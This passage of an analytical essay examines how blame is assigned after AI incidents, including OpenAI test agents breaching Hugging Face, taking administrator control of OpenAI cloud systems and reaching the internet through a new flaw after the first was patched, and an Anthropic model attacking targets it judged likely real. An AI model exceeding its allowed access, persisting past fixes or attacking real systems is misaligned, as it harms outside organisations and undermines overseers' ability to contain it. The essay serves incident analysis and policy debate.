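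Unlike in the case of Hale's clip, the AI system responsible for an incident may still be running. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its servers, but only OpenAI could switch them off, and OpenAI did not stop the test until it had investigated the July 19 alert. On July 19, the agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. Shutting down an AI system at its source requires knowing whose system it is, so slow attribution can delay containment even when there is no dispute.

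The second danger, fixing the wrong cause, is better documented. On July 5, after a software server failed, OpenAI's staff found that an intruder had taken control of it. They blocked the flaw, reported it to the software's maker and restarted the hacking tests on July 7. A day later the agents began reaching the internet through a different flaw. The repair was sound, but it addressed only the software, and the agents' persistence mattered at least as much.

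In July, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. It said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In September, Anthropic reported a test in which it edited the record of one incident to include stronger signs that the targets were real. Claude Mythos 5 recognized that real harm had become more likely but still attacked, a tendency that repairing the connection alone would not have fixed.

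In both cases, the first diagnosis was too narrow. Neither company was in a public fight over blame at the time, so the claim that such a fight would make narrow diagnoses more common is an inference. It is plausible because each side would prefer a cause that somebody else has to fix.

There is a documented case of concealment from before these four events. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car stopped, then pulled toward the curb and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's report to federal regulators left out the dragging. The company later admitted submitting a false report to influence the investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. Because the human driver had caused the first collision, it was easier for the company to leave out what its own system did next.

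OpenAI and Anthropic both came forward, and in the Philadelphia case Anthropic could probably have kept quiet without anyone finding out. But a list of known incidents leaves out any that companies successfully hid. Philip Torr, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that some companies might not have been as forthcoming. If companies face subpoenas and lawsuits for reporting incidents but no consequences for staying silent, the next company has less reason to report. It is unknown whether the response to OpenAI has already had that effect.

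A real AI failure could also be dismissed as a political story. After Anthropic announced the espionage campaign, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, called for urgent regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that people seeking regulatory capture were manipulating him. LeCun dismissed the concern by questioning motives, but the incident involved people misusing an AI system rather than the system failing, and he wasn't speaking for a party.

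The Hugging Face breach, an AI failure, drew a bipartisan response. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two days after OpenAI's admission, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the breach as an example. The idea that partisanship distorts blame for AI failures is therefore an inference. Such distortion would be more likely if an incident involved a company whose head finances one party, because partisans would then have a familiar figure to blame or defend.

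Based on a preliminary finding, Mullin's remarks appear to be an example of the fifth distortion, blaming AI for an ordinary failure. He repeated an anonymous guess to a national audience while the FAA's evidence favored a network fault. There is no sign that anyone acted on the guess. The White House dismissed its national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, within a week of the ground stop, but officials were by then describing the outages as separate technical failures, so the dismissal can't be attributed to Mullin's theory. If officials had accepted the theory, they might have switched off the new routing tool and left the network as fragile as before.

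### The case for arguing about the cause

Disputes over blame also catch mistakes, some of them dangerous. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into Pentagon computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the attacks to two teenagers in California and an Israeli teenager who had helped them. If officials had acted on their first suspicion, they would have punished the wrong country.

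The breach of Hugging Face could have produced the same mistake. On July 16, the best-known precedent for an AI-run break-in was the 2025 campaign that Anthropic had attributed to China. For illustration, suppose an official considered only two suspects and put 85% on a Chinese state group and 15% on criminals. If her threshold for retaliation was 80%, she would act. If a skeptic persuaded her to keep 10% for a suspect missing from her list, the Chinese group's share would fall to 76.5% and she would wait. Five days later she would learn that the missing suspect was an American company. Leaving out a suspect inflates the others' shares, and people who object to an accusation are often the ones who point out the omission.

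Outside pressure may also have produced better evidence. Within days of OpenAI's admission, AI executives were demanding more detail (Forlini, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). On July 28 OpenAI named the software its agents had exploited, which Hugging Face's account had left out, and in August it published a long technical report. The effect of the pressure is hard to judge because OpenAI had already promised a report. OpenAI also brought in two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. Leal and Musgrave's experiment suggests that both parties would find such groups more convincing than an intelligence agency.

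An accusation against Modal Labs was also corrected after scrutiny. Following reports that the agents had got into Modal's systems too, Hugging Face revised its account to say that Modal's infrastructure was sound and that a Modal customer had left an unprotected service online (Forlini, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026).

Arguing over who caused an incident improves the attribution only when outsiders can test it. Hugging Face could compare its own logs with OpenAI's. The Philadelphia police had only one line in a spam folder. Critics of the espionage report could show that evidence was missing, but not that the conclusion was wrong. Duffy and Mullin's disagreement was less useful because neither gave the public anything to check.

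Doubt about the cause is a better reason to delay punishment than to delay a shutdown. A developer that was running hacking agents when it read Hugging Face's post on July 16 could have asked whether the intruder was one of them. If pausing its tests needlessly would do 1 unit of harm, and letting a responsible system run would do 30, the developer should have paused if the chance that its agent was responsible was above about 3%. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day, but only to find out whether OpenAI itself was a victim.
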